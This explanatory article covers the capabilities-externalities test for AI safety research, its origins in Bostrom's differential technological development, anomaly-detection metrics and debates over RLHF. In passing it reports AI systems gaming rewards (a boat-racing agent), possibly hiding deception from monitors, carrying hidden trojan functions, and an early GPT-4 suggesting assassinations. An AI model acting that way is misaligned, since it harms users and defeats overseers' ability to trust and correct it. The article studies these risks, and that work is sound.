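# The capabilities-externalities test for AI safety research

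## Where the argument came from

The capabilities-externalities test is a standard for judging research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). To pass it, a safety method must make AI systems safer than ordinary progress in the field would have made them. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika set out the test in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), and in 2024 they and their co-authors turned it into a statistic for comparing benchmarks. The idea behind it goes back to a 2002 proposal about dangerous technologies in general.

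An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into categories. Safety researchers want it to detect pictures that fit none of its categories, so that it can alert a person instead of guessing. They call this anomaly detection, and they test it by mixing strange pictures in with ordinary ones. A larger classifier may do better on this test even if its engineers were only trying to improve accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted results for models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that among ordinary models, the more accurate ones also tended to detect anomalies better.

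A safety researcher could use the larger model, report its higher anomaly score and call it a safety result. The score would be correct, but the improvement would have happened anyway, and the larger model was also more capable.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. A safety metric is a number meant to measure one safety property, such as how reliably a model flags unfamiliar inputs. General capabilities are broad abilities rather than skill in one narrow application. Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples are accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and sequential decision making, which means choosing a series of actions, as in a game. They say "typical" because of the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all mathematically possible tasks.

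Economists use "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, like the smoke from a factory. A capabilities externality is an increase in general capabilities that is a side effect of work on a safety goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not consider such increases bad in themselves. A more intelligent system can avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if it goes wrong or if someone directs it maliciously. So when a safety metric and general capabilities rise together, the effect on overall safety is unclear. The dangers they have in mind include existential risk (x-risk), the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential. They note that many people think x-risk from AI is improbable, and that some estimates of its probability over the next century are single-digit percentages.

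### The order in which technologies arrive

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to improve safety "differentially", a word for which they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom surveyed the ways humanity might come to a permanent bad end and drew some lessons for policy, including one he called differential technological development.

He starts from the view that it is probably impossible to prevent people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least while the world has many independent powers and little surveillance. He thinks an imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals. But it would not be enough for self-replicating nanobots, microscopic machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, because a single breach could end humanity.

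People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom advises slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

The order in which technologies arrive matters even if all of them arrive in the end, because one order may lead to a catastrophe that another avoids. If defences against nanobots exist before many independent powers can build destructive ones, attackers will face those defences. If the weapons come first, the world is vulnerable until the defences catch up. Secrecy will do little to shorten that period, because it is extremely hard to stop a technology spreading further once many parties have it.

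Bostrom also describes a middle category of developments that help offence and defence equally. He writes that these are neutral for security, except when a country "we identify as responsible" makes them and gains an advantage over potential enemies. The larger image classifier is more like these developments than like a vaccine, since building it advances a safety property and general capabilities together.

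The 2022 paper changes Bostrom's idea. Bostrom compares separate technologies, such as a vaccine and a weaponised virus. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two properties of the same model, which are much harder to separate. They also adopt only half of Bostrom's advice. They ask safety researchers to work on the protective side "while other researchers advance general capabilities", but they do not ask those others to slow down.

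The main doubt about the principle is whether anyone can tell in advance which work is protective. Bostrom's own paper is an awkward case, because he lists superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human level) among the technologies most worth promoting. He knew it had its own dangers, but he thought humanity would have to face them eventually anyway, and that getting superintelligence early would reduce other risks.

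Bostrom's argument was about the order in which superintelligence and nanotechnology should arrive. If superintelligence came first, it could advise on policy, and it would speed up work on nanotechnology enough to shorten the time between dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence safer. One possible exception was that nanotechnology would help with "uploading", the copying of a human mind into a computer, which some might prefer as a route to superintelligence. Bostrom then turned to other technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks: intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance. He saw a strong initial case for pursuing these as vigorously as possible, since they can make people smarter and make necessary regulation easier to enforce.

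Twenty years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the same paper to argue that safety research should avoid general gains in machine intelligence. They apply the same principle with different forecasts, and those forecasts determine whether, under the principle, a researcher should build smarter machines or leave that to others.

Some of Bostrom's other examples partly answer this. People can tell a protective technology such as a vaccine from a biological weapon without forecasting the whole century, and a fair number of other technologies are about as easy to sort. Broad, enabling technologies are harder, and intelligence is probably the broadest of all. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer more generally that people often improve the distant future without knowing its details, for instance by saving for retirement decades ahead. Many designers of early Internet protocols left out security, and the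 network is less secure today as a result.

AI researchers can also replace part of the forecast with a measurement, by checking how a method affects a safety metric and general capabilities in present models. This is better than sorting research by intuition, but it only settles the immediate effect, and most of the doubt is about later effects. An idea that leaves today's accuracy unchanged may still prove essential to a more capable system in five years, and measurements on today's models wouldn't show that.

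### The 2021 list of problems

The nearer ancestor of the test is a research agenda. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, listed four areas of machine learning (ML) in which they thought researchers could start work at once:

- Robustness is the ability to withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car has to cope with a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down.
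- Monitoring means detecting misuse, unfamiliar inputs and functions hidden inside a model. An attacker might, for example, train a face-recognition system to open the door to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.
- Alignment is the attempt to build models that represent human values and pursue them safely. One of their cautionary cases is a program that got a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.
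- External safety covers the surroundings in which people run AI systems, such as insecure software or institutions that make bad decisions. Hendrycks and Mazeika later listed this area as "systemic safety".

They also gave reasons not to wait for ordinary engineering to deliver all this. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense finding that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in development. Older methods for checking software do not transfer well to networks whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that are hard to interpret. Competition also pushes companies to cut corners. Boeing, for example, kept unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals, and two crashes killed 346 people.

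They define ML safety research broadly, as "ML research aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and on long-tail risks, which are rare but severe. They then narrow their focus to "cases where greater capabilities can be expected to decrease safety", or where a safety problem will become harder within the decade for some other reason.

Several of their examples fit that rule. Language models of the time repeated more misconceptions as they grew larger. Larger versions of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, picked up arithmetic without being explicitly taught it, which suggested that later models might unexpectedly pick up hazardous abilities too. A model that plans well could become skilled at hiding deception from the people who monitor it. In cases like these, a researcher can't wait for the next model to remove the problem.

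This rule for choosing problems is close to the later test, but it doesn't restrict the method. It would allow a researcher to choose a problem that gets worse with scale and then attack it with a method that makes models more capable in general. Hendrycks and colleagues do not ask researchers to check for this anywhere in the September 2021 version of the paper, including the appendix.

The appendix rates each problem's priority on three factors: importance, neglectedness (how few people work on the problem) and tractability (how much progress to expect). It defines importance as the amount of risk that substantial progress would reduce. The scheme doesn't subtract for risk that the same progress might add, though one would expect to find such a deduction there.

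They came closest to such a rule when discussing cybersecurity. Tools for defending computers can also help attackers, so they recommended techniques that are "clearly defensive". This limits side effects, but only in one application, and it covers attack tools without mentioning general capabilities. Elsewhere they described well-meaning scientists and engineers who modernised the world and hastened climate change in the process. They meant this as a lesson about AI systems that pursue goals, and did not apply it to safety research itself.

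The test for side effects appears in the 2022 paper. The same concern is one of the three pillars of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts that warns against advancing capabilities "in the name of safety". The series describes an approach that some of its writers had been developing in academia for several years, so the concern probably predates its publication.

### Machines that do philosophy

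Value clarification is one research area that the new constraint changed substantially. It starts from the problem that people must give an AI system some stand-in for what they value, and the stand-in may be wrong or go out of date. Moral views on many questions have shifted within a few decades, and new questions will arise, such as what to do if many people start spending most of their time talking to chatbots.

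In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed building a system that can reason about values and "philosophize at an expert level". They suggested starting with the philosophy olympiad, a contest for school pupils, much as other researchers were using the mathematics olympiad to train systems towards expert mathematics. A model might also read historical philosophy papers in chronological order and predict how much each would influence the literature. Other systems could simulate the deliberation people use to reconcile their principles with their particular judgements. They hoped systems would eventually work out robust positions by arguing them through in dialogue. They set no limit on the methods researchers might use.

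In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika kept value clarification as a research area but added a limit. They wrote that work on it should use existing capabilities and "avoid advancing general research, truth-finding, or contemplation capabilities". They also raised their rating of its importance from two points out of three to three.

The limit matters more for value clarification than for other areas, because both papers give it the lowest score for tractability. According to the 2021 appendix, that score can mean either that the area is stuck on conceptual problems or that productive work in it probably needs far more advanced ML capabilities. For a researcher who took the second reading, the obvious next step was to make models better at reasoning, but after 2022 anyone who accepted the constraint could no longer do that. Hendrycks and Mazeika would have safety researchers wait for the rest of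 the field to improve such abilities and then use them.

They still have high hopes for the area. They imagine advanced systems that produce original insights and write seminal philosophy papers, and a system that could do so would very likely be a strong researcher in other subjects. The hope and the limit are compatible only if the limit applies to what safety researchers contribute, not to what the finished system can do. On that reading, others build the reasoning ability and safety researchers direct it at moral questions. The work may not be so easy to divide, since training a model to argue better about ethics may well make it argue better about everything else.

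## How a safety method is judged against general capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that intelligence can help or harm safety. They support this with a distinction from moral philosophy between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be well informed, curious and careful in its reasoning without being honest or kind. The textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* applies this distinction to language models. More capable models are better at avoiding harmful answers, but better reasoning might also make them better at deceiving people.

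### Why a better safety score is not enough

Pretraining is another case, like the larger image classifier, in which ordinary AI research improves safety metrics. Engineers train a model on a large general collection of data before they adapt it to a task. This makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect something similar from better "world models", the knowledge an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. An agent that predicts well should cause fewer accidents, and it can also do more. Planning further ahead might also make an agent more careful about irreversible steps and let it reach harder goals.

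The 2022 paper uses three models to illustrate why this makes safety scores hard to interpret. Model A is the baseline. Model B scores higher than A on the safety metric and has the same general capabilities. Model C scores higher than A on both. Judged by safety scores alone, B and C are both improvements, but only B is clearly safer. C does not change the safety-capabilities balance, which is how safe a system is relative to how capable it is.

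A formula from an earlier part of the paper helps to explain how a real gain on a safety metric can come with higher total risk:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and common a source of danger is, exposure is how far people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. But suppose, with invented numbers, that the factors do multiply, and that better anomaly detection cuts exposure by 20% while the intelligence that came with it makes the hazard 30% worse. Risk then rises by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. If the hazard had grown by only 10%, risk would have fallen by 12%. Nobody knows these numbers for a real model, so researchers have to rely on what they can measure.

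The early training of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows that a model can improve in one respect that safety researchers care about while becoming more dangerous in another. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how OpenAI first trained the model on human feedback to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to be harmless. A tester who used the model between these two stages reported that it tried to satisfy any request. When the tester posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. That version did what its user wanted, which is alignment in one sense, but releasing it would have made misuse easier. No one has suggested that OpenAI planned to release it as a finished product.

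Some people doubt that safety and capabilities can be usefully separated. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in January 2023 that people treat capabilities and alignment as independent directions, but "they're almost the same thing". According to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he thought that progress on capabilities had let OpenAI make its systems safer, and that progress on safety had let it make them more capable.

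He may be right about the history, which fits the example of pretraining. But a weak model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe however badly it behaves, so safety matters most once models are strong enough to cause one. Reaching that point sooner does not help in itself.

### Two measurements

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to take two measurements of a new safety method:

1. How much does it improve the safety metric? This might be a model's accuracy under deliberate attack, or its score for detecting anomalies.
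2. How much can it raise general capabilities? Nobody can measure these directly, so researchers use correlates, such as accuracy on ImageNet or the score an agent reaches in Atari video games.

The second question is about what people could do with the method, not just what happened in one experiment. For example, a technique that doesn't improve the accuracy of a small model might considerably improve that of a larger one.

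The worked example is anomaly detection. A detector scores each picture by how strange it seems, for instance giving a higher score when the classifier has low confidence in its best label. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of strange pictures the detector catches against the share of ordinary pictures it flags by mistake, as the threshold for raising an alarm varies. AUROC equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen strange picture a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

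The paper plots the AUROC of ImageNet models against their accuracy. Ordinary models form a trend line. Making a classifier larger moves it up this line, while other methods raise its AUROC above the line with little or no gain in accuracy.

Extending the trend line to 100% accuracy gives an AUROC of only about 88%. At that AUROC, a classifier that never mislabelled an ordinary photograph would still pick the wrong picture as the anomaly in about 12 out of 100 pairs. This extrapolates beyond any model yet built, and the true trend may bend. If the estimate is roughly right, improving accuracy alone will never produce an excellent anomaly detector, and researchers will have to work on detection itself.

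Suppose that the trend is a rise of 0.5 points in AUROC for each point of accuracy, and that a classifier on the trend line has 80% accuracy and 78% AUROC. A researcher tries three ways of improving the classifier.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC predicted by the trend | Gain beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 80 | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| Larger classifier | 84 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
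| Original with an added detector | 80 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Classifier with a new training method | 84 | 83 | 80 | 3 |

The last column is differential safety progress, the gain in safety beyond what the gain in general capabilities would bring. It equals ΔS − b × ΔC, where ΔS is the change in the safety metric, ΔC is the change in capabilities and b is the slope of the trend. For the new training method, that is 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. The larger classifier and the added detector both reach an AUROC of 80, but only the detector provides a safety gain that the field would not have made anyway.

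Whether a method beats the trend depends on which models set it. A method that beats today's line may be only average if next year's ordinary classifiers all lie above that line. The plot also leaves out things that matter to engineers, such as the computing power and data a method needs.

### Improving the balance or avoiding side effects

The new training method in the table improves the safety-capabilities balance, and by more than the added detector does. It therefore meets the rule that safety research should improve this balance. It breaks a stricter rule, that safety research should avoid raising general capabilities at all, because it adds four points of accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the weaker rule to everyone and suggest the stricter one for researchers who want to be more cautious.

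One reason they give for the stricter rule is that safety research should improve safety more than would have happened by default. This supports only the weaker rule, because the training method also improves AUROC more than would have happened by default. The stricter rule needs their other premise, that extra intelligence has mixed effects, and a judgement that researchers should avoid mixed effects even when accepting them would improve safety more.

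They also speak of improving a safety-capabilities "ratio", though they add "so to speak". It would be a mistake to calculate one, because the two scales have no common unit and no natural zero. Dividing AUROC by accuracy gives 0.975 for the original classifier and about 0.952 for the larger one, which makes the larger one look worse. But an AUROC of 50% is only guessing, so it would be just as reasonable to count from there. The original then scores 28/80, or 0.350, and the larger one 30/84, or about 0.357, which makes the larger one look better. The added detector and the new training method also switch order. The ratio therefore can't mean much more than "safer for its level of capability".

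Comparing models with a trend line avoids this problem, but a method can then score well just by lowering accuracy. A method that lowered accuracy by four points and left AUROC unchanged would show a gain of two points beyond the trend. The model would be safer than others of the same accuracy, but few engineers would want to use it.

Altman's remark led to an argument online about the stricter rule. One defender drew on a distinction in ethics between a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which people follow when they choose. For example, a driver may ultimately want a safe journey, but will usually do better by keeping to the speed limit than by working out the safest speed at every bend. The defender accepted that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters, but wanted researchers to aim for minimal side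 effects. Estimates of the balance are uncertain, and researchers face competition and strong incentives to make models more capable. They can easily persuade themselves that a gain in capabilities will benefit safety later. A large field can also check more easily whether a method raised accuracy than whether it will reduce risk in ten years.

A critic in the same discussion thought that this would give up too much, because ten units of safety with one unit of capabilities are worth more than one unit of safety alone. The critic proposed subtracting the harm of faster progress from the safety gained, with each unit of progress counting as X units of harm. If we use accuracy in the table as the measure of progress, the new training method is worth 5 − 4X and the added detector is worth 2, so the training method is better whenever X is below 0.75.

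This has the same form as the formula for differential progress, with X in place of b. But b measures how much AUROC has tended to rise with each point of accuracy, not how much harm that point does. Someone who thinks X is very large will in practice follow the stricter rule.

The critic guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The defender argued that a single project, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which trained language models on human feedback, made ChatGPT arrive considerably earlier and so drew billions of dollars into the field. The critic thought the publicity around ChatGPT's release was more to blame. Neither had much data. Both could be partly right, since the average safety project may have almost no effect on the pace of AI while a few have a large one. If so, there is more reason to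 scrutinize the few projects that seem likely to be widely adopted than to hold every project to the stricter rule.

Guest and colleagues suggest a middle course for governments and charities that fund alignment research. They recommend that funders start with the projects that have the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness, mainly because companies already have good reason to pay for usefulness. Once those projects are funded, a funder with more to spend can reasonably support projects with lower ratios. They also propose sharing some dual-use findings only with groups that work on reducing risk, so that a researcher could pursue a method that fails the stricter rule while limiting the damage.

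### Three objections

Some researchers argue that they have to advance capabilities to study certain long-term safety problems, because current models don't show those problems yet. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already work on many important and neglected problems, while research on general capabilities is not neglected. As with value clarification, they would leave building stronger models to the rest of the field. They don't want this to set safety and capabilities researchers against each other, and compare the two groups to security engineers and other software engineers, who work alongside each other.

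This is a good argument against building a larger model just to study it early, because much of what researchers would learn will be available to everyone a little later. It is a weaker argument against a safety method that happens to raise accuracy, because waiting does not remove the side effect. If researchers refused all such methods indefinitely, some safety problems might never get solved. The argument also assumes that useful work remains to be done on existing models, and the case for accepting some gain in capabilities would be stronger if none did.

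Some teams that believe they have the best motives object that they must build strong AI before less careful competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it "highly dubious" that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they write, this would not necessarily reduce risk more than putting the same resources into safety research.

The reply is short for such a large question. In its favour, any team can think its own motives are the purest, and if several teams act on that belief, they will all go faster. Against it, a careful team that holds back may leave the lead to a careless one, and a careful leader could perhaps use its advantage to slow down at the most dangerous stage. The two measurements don't help much here because they can show what a method does to a model, while the dispute is about how competitors would respond and what a leading company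 would do with its lead.

Altman had a different case for moving quickly. He hoped for several very capable systems, so that nobody would become too powerful, and he thought competition was good at least until AI reached roughly human generality. He also favoured releasing systems gradually so that society had time to adapt. His case does not require one well-meaning team to stay ahead, so doubting that a lead would last is not an objection to it.

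Some people worry that safety work will make AI look safer than it is and lead companies to release models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered in 2022 that many companies clearly had no credible safety effort yet. Their example was Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, which had no safety research team. They agreed that the field should guard against false confidence in the future, as other industries do.

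Guest and colleagues take the danger more seriously, though they still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if people manage its risks. They recommend outside auditors and a norm that researchers say whether a technique will keep working as models become more capable. They also recommend that developers be able to change or withdraw a system after release if serious problems appear.

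They describe a related problem that can arise even when everyone judges the risks correctly. A developer bears only part of the cost of an accident, so a safety improvement may make a release worthwhile for the developer but still harmful to society overall. They call this the "dangerous valley". In an invented example, releasing a system would bring benefits of 10, all to the developer, and the developer would pay a fifth of any damage. If the expected damage is 60, the developer's share is 12, so it doesn't release the system. A new safety method then halves the expected damage to 30, which reduces the developer's share to 6. The developer now releases the system, and society as a whole is worse off by 20.

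The method in this example could pass even the stricter rule, since it might raise the safety metric without adding to general capabilities. The harm comes from the decision to release, so Guest and colleagues suggest licensing, which would let a regulator block a release that carries more risk than society is willing to accept.

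## Which safety goals count as separate from capabilities

Researchers can apply the test before they have any measurements by filling in the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire in an appendix to Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper. It has 15 questions about how a piece of research affects existential risk. Some need a written answer and others have a box to tick. Questions 8 to 14 cover the relation between safety and capabilities.

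| No. | Question, in brief | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Does the approach trade off strongly against intelligence, other general capabilities or economic usefulness? | A tick suggests that competitive pressure will keep people from using it unless regulations require it. |
| 9 | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | Written answer. The simplest case is a gain in safety with no appreciable externality. |
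| 10 | How might the work hasten general capabilities or x-risks? | Written answer. Researchers have to argue against their own work. |
| 11 | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | A tick suggests clear externalities. |
| 12 | Does it help research towards general goals, such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness? | A tick weakens the case that the work improves the balance. |
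| 13 | In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? | A tick suggests that the skill goes with general intelligence. |
| 14 | Does safety improve along with, or because of, advances in other capabilities or in the study of AI? | A tick suggests relatively high externalities. |

No single answer is decisive. A tick at question 8 means that a method may reduce capabilities too much, while ticks at 11, 12 and 14 mean that it may increase them too much. A method with no ticks has to leave capabilities roughly unchanged.

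Question 13 relies on evidence about people, the only general intelligences anyone could study in 2022. This evidence may be misleading because a language model learns all its skills from the same training, so two abilities that vary independently in people may improve together in a model.

### Safety that costs accuracy

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers. One paper introduced the standard form of adversarial training, a defence against people who alter pictures slightly to fool a classifier. During training, a program searches for the small changes that cause the network the most error, and the network learns from the altered pictures.

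They left boxes 11 to 14 empty because the method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and requires considerably more computation for training. At question 10, they admitted that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. They considered this a one-off gain that left little room for further improvement and was not part of the paper being assessed.

Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked box 8 (competitive pressures) for adversarial training. Most people who use image classifiers in practice don't use it because of its trade-offs, so a method can satisfy even the stricter rule against side effects and protect hardly anyone. They hope that versions with smaller trade-offs will eventually be worth using, especially where safety is critical.

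Whether a form of adversarial training that loses less accuracy has a capabilities externality depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary classifier has 80% accuracy, an adversarially trained one has 65%, and a better form of adversarial training reaches 72%. The new method is seven points more accurate than the old defence but eight points less accurate than the ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier seems the right baseline, since most engineers would otherwise use it.

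The same problem could be worse for work on power aversion, which aims to stop models from gaining more power than they need. In *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside expected this work to reduce general capabilities by default, because it restricts a model's options. They also reported the objection that no military would want such a model without international coordination. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a forum post whose title refers to the probability of catastrophe, adds that financial incentives may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research. Cautious companies face the same incentives, but their leaders' values partly counteract them. If that is right, reckless companies, which most need safety methods that reduce capabilities, will be the last to adopt them.

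The sheet for Jiminy Cricket has the opposite flaw, a small externality. Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text adventure games in which researchers, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, labelled actions as morally good or bad so that they could measure an agent's conduct separately from its score in the game. To finish their experiments in reasonable time, they changed a widely used software library to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generate text faster. Under question 10, they wrote that this "contributes to general capabilities research".

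They left box 12 empty, although efficiency is on its list of general goals. They reasoned that the change was a minor part of the work and that other tools already gave similar speed-ups. This is probably fair, but it shows how much the sheet depends on researchers' judgement of their own work. All five examples are papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika believe reduce x-risk, so readers don't see them fail a paper.

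### Splitting truthfulness

Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is accurate if its beliefs are correct, calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. They count accuracy as a general capability and advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

A model can have any of these without the others. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is being honest when it says so, even though it is wrong. A model that guesses on a set of yes-or-no questions is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a 50% chance and is right half the time, though its answers are useless.

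The choice of metric can undo this separation. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The ignorant model above scores 0.25. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right nine times in ten scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is right more often. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore advise against using the Brier score as the main summary of calibration. They prefer measures such as expected calibration error, which compares how confident a model is with how often it is right and would be zero for both models.

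Many calibration methods adjust a finished model's confidence without changing its accuracy, so their separation from capabilities follows almost directly from how they work. Honesty is less clearly separate. Hendrycks and Woodside saw little evidence that models become more honest as they become more capable, and they thought lying might work better for a more capable model. But a tool that detects lies could also uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't use, which developers could then draw on. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest studying a model's concept of truth instead of extracting what it knows, which might reduce this risk.

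*Safety isn't safety without a social model* objects to truthfulness as a safety goal because people can ask a truthful AI for help building an unsafe one. An honest model could be used the same way if it knew enough. Separating honesty from truthfulness limits what safety researchers add to a model's knowledge, but not what people do with the knowledge it already has.

### Task preferences and moral values

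Companies have long used people's choices to improve search, advertising, translation and recommendations. Language-model developers do something similar when they ask people to compare summaries, answers or pieces of code. Hendrycks and Mazeika call what these models learn "task preferences" and think developers often present them as human values. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to please them may simply become more capable. For example, someone comparing two summaries will usually pick the one that shows a better understanding of the original.

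Hendrycks and Woodside suggest modelling moral values instead. These include intrinsic goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and normative factors, the considerations that make actions right or wrong, such as a parent's special duty to a child. They add that moral values should remain relevant in a world very different from ours, whereas a taste in films or book summaries may not. Researchers could still raise general capabilities by accident, for example by building a better predictor of the world to apply moral theories that judge actions by their consequences. Hendrycks and Woodside would have them use models' existing predictive abilities.

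Modeling ethics instead of people's preferences avoids much of the externality, but it addresses a different problem. A model that understands friendship and duty very well may still misunderstand a request to tidy up a folder of files. Hendrycks and Woodside list several other criticisms, which they don't necessarily accept. One is that ethics is too unsettled to teach to a machine, so it would be better to model people's preferences. Another is that few machine-learning researchers have studied ethics, and poor work by the rest might become influential.

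They similarly assessed a dozen research areas, looking at how general progress affects each one and how work in it affects general capabilities. The table shows some of these assessments.

| Area | Effect of general progress on the area | Effect of the area on general capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Power aversion | Probably harmful, since seeking power becomes more rewarding | Lowers them by default |
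| Resistance to attack | Helps very little | Lowers accuracy in vision; attacks written by people seem to improve text models |
| Anomaly detection | Helps somewhat | Small, especially when the model is fixed |
| Detecting hidden functions ("trojans") | No known effect | Unlikely to raise them |
| Transparency (understanding a model's inner workings) | Models have become harder to understand | None so far |
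| Forecasting for political leaders | Better information retrieval could help | May prove hard to avoid |
| Cooperation between AI systems | Mixed | Training agents to play games better could raise them; giving them a disposition to help should do so less |

Some entries are based on experiments, especially those showing that adversarial training reduces accuracy in vision. Others are informed guesses, and Hendrycks and Woodside accept that they may have to curtail an area if its externalities prove unacceptable. They therefore treat forecasting as tentative. Exceptional forecasting skill is not strongly related to IQ in people, which counts in favour of forecasting on question 13, but they also quote the objection that "the essence of intelligence is prediction".

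### The dispute over human feedback

The full list at question 12 includes "executing clear instructions", "helpfulness" and "informativeness". These are main aims of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained further to give answers that the second rates highly. Much RLHF research therefore gets a tick by definition, without any measurement.

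In the online argument over Altman's remark, the critic of the stricter rule complained that people were using "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. The defender replied that the listed items are general abilities useful for almost any purpose. This is convincing for reasoning and planning, but less so for following instructions. A model may already be able to do a task but fail to do it when asked, and training it to comply then changes its behaviour more than its intelligence. In practice, the changes in behaviour and intelligence are hard to separate, because raters reward correct answers as well as obedient ones.

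Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks the simplest plausible way to align a model is for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to judge its actions and train it towards those they rate highly. He expected this to run into trouble when people can't evaluate the consequences of an action, or when a model behaves well until it can do serious harm. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to had little interest in these problems because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons. Building the basic version let researchers study where it fails. Its components are also used in more ambitious proposals such as "debate", in which AI systems argue so that a person can judge between them.

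Christiano argued that RLHF research sped up capabilities only slightly, because training on good examples works nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He also worried that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate what models could do, making progress later and more abrupt. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

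Hendrycks and Mazeika had excused the faster version of GPT-2 on similar grounds, since other tools could already do the job. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, this defence removes the benefits of doing it for safety along with the harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is reasonable, but it applies to the harm too, so his defence still depends on the benefits of early RLHF outweighing the harm of shortening the timeline by days.

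The commenters did have one comparison to argue over, between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, trained on highly rated answers, and the later text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Others noted that the two models might also differ in their underlying training data. A critic brought up Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, and thought its behaviour made it commercially unviable. But the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was a guess, and another commenter blamed its faults on poor training in general.

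Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought forward powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Only part of this would be due to RLHF, since ChatGPT also had a better underlying model than GPT-3 and was free and easy to use. Both figures are judgements, and even the larger one could be worth accepting if the work made later alignment research much more productive.

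### Safety that sells

The critic in the argument over Altman's remark objected more broadly that any work that makes practical systems more robust will make AI products more valuable, because unreliable systems are hard to sell. The same applies to honesty, since companies hesitate to release a model that confidently says false things. On this view, nearly all useful safety work has this side effect, regardless of how it affects accuracy.

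The defender distinguished commercial value from general capability. A company may earn more from a model that resists attack even if the model is no better at reasoning. The defender granted that safer products could bring dangerous AI sooner, but thought this effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. Worrying about every such effect would also mean objecting to talk about x-risk, which draws attention and perhaps investment to AI.

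Part of this reply is based on measurement. Accuracy on ImageNet predicts how well a vision model does on many other tasks, and adversarial training lowers it. The defender would also move the boundary in response to such results. If work on resisting attacks became the best way to raise accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move on. The claim that commercial value has little effect on the pace of AI is a judgement, for which the defender gave no estimate. A loss of economic usefulness also counts against a method at question 8 of the x-risk sheet, but a gain does not count as an externality. This asymmetry makes sense only if wider use of safe methods does more good than the extra investment does harm.

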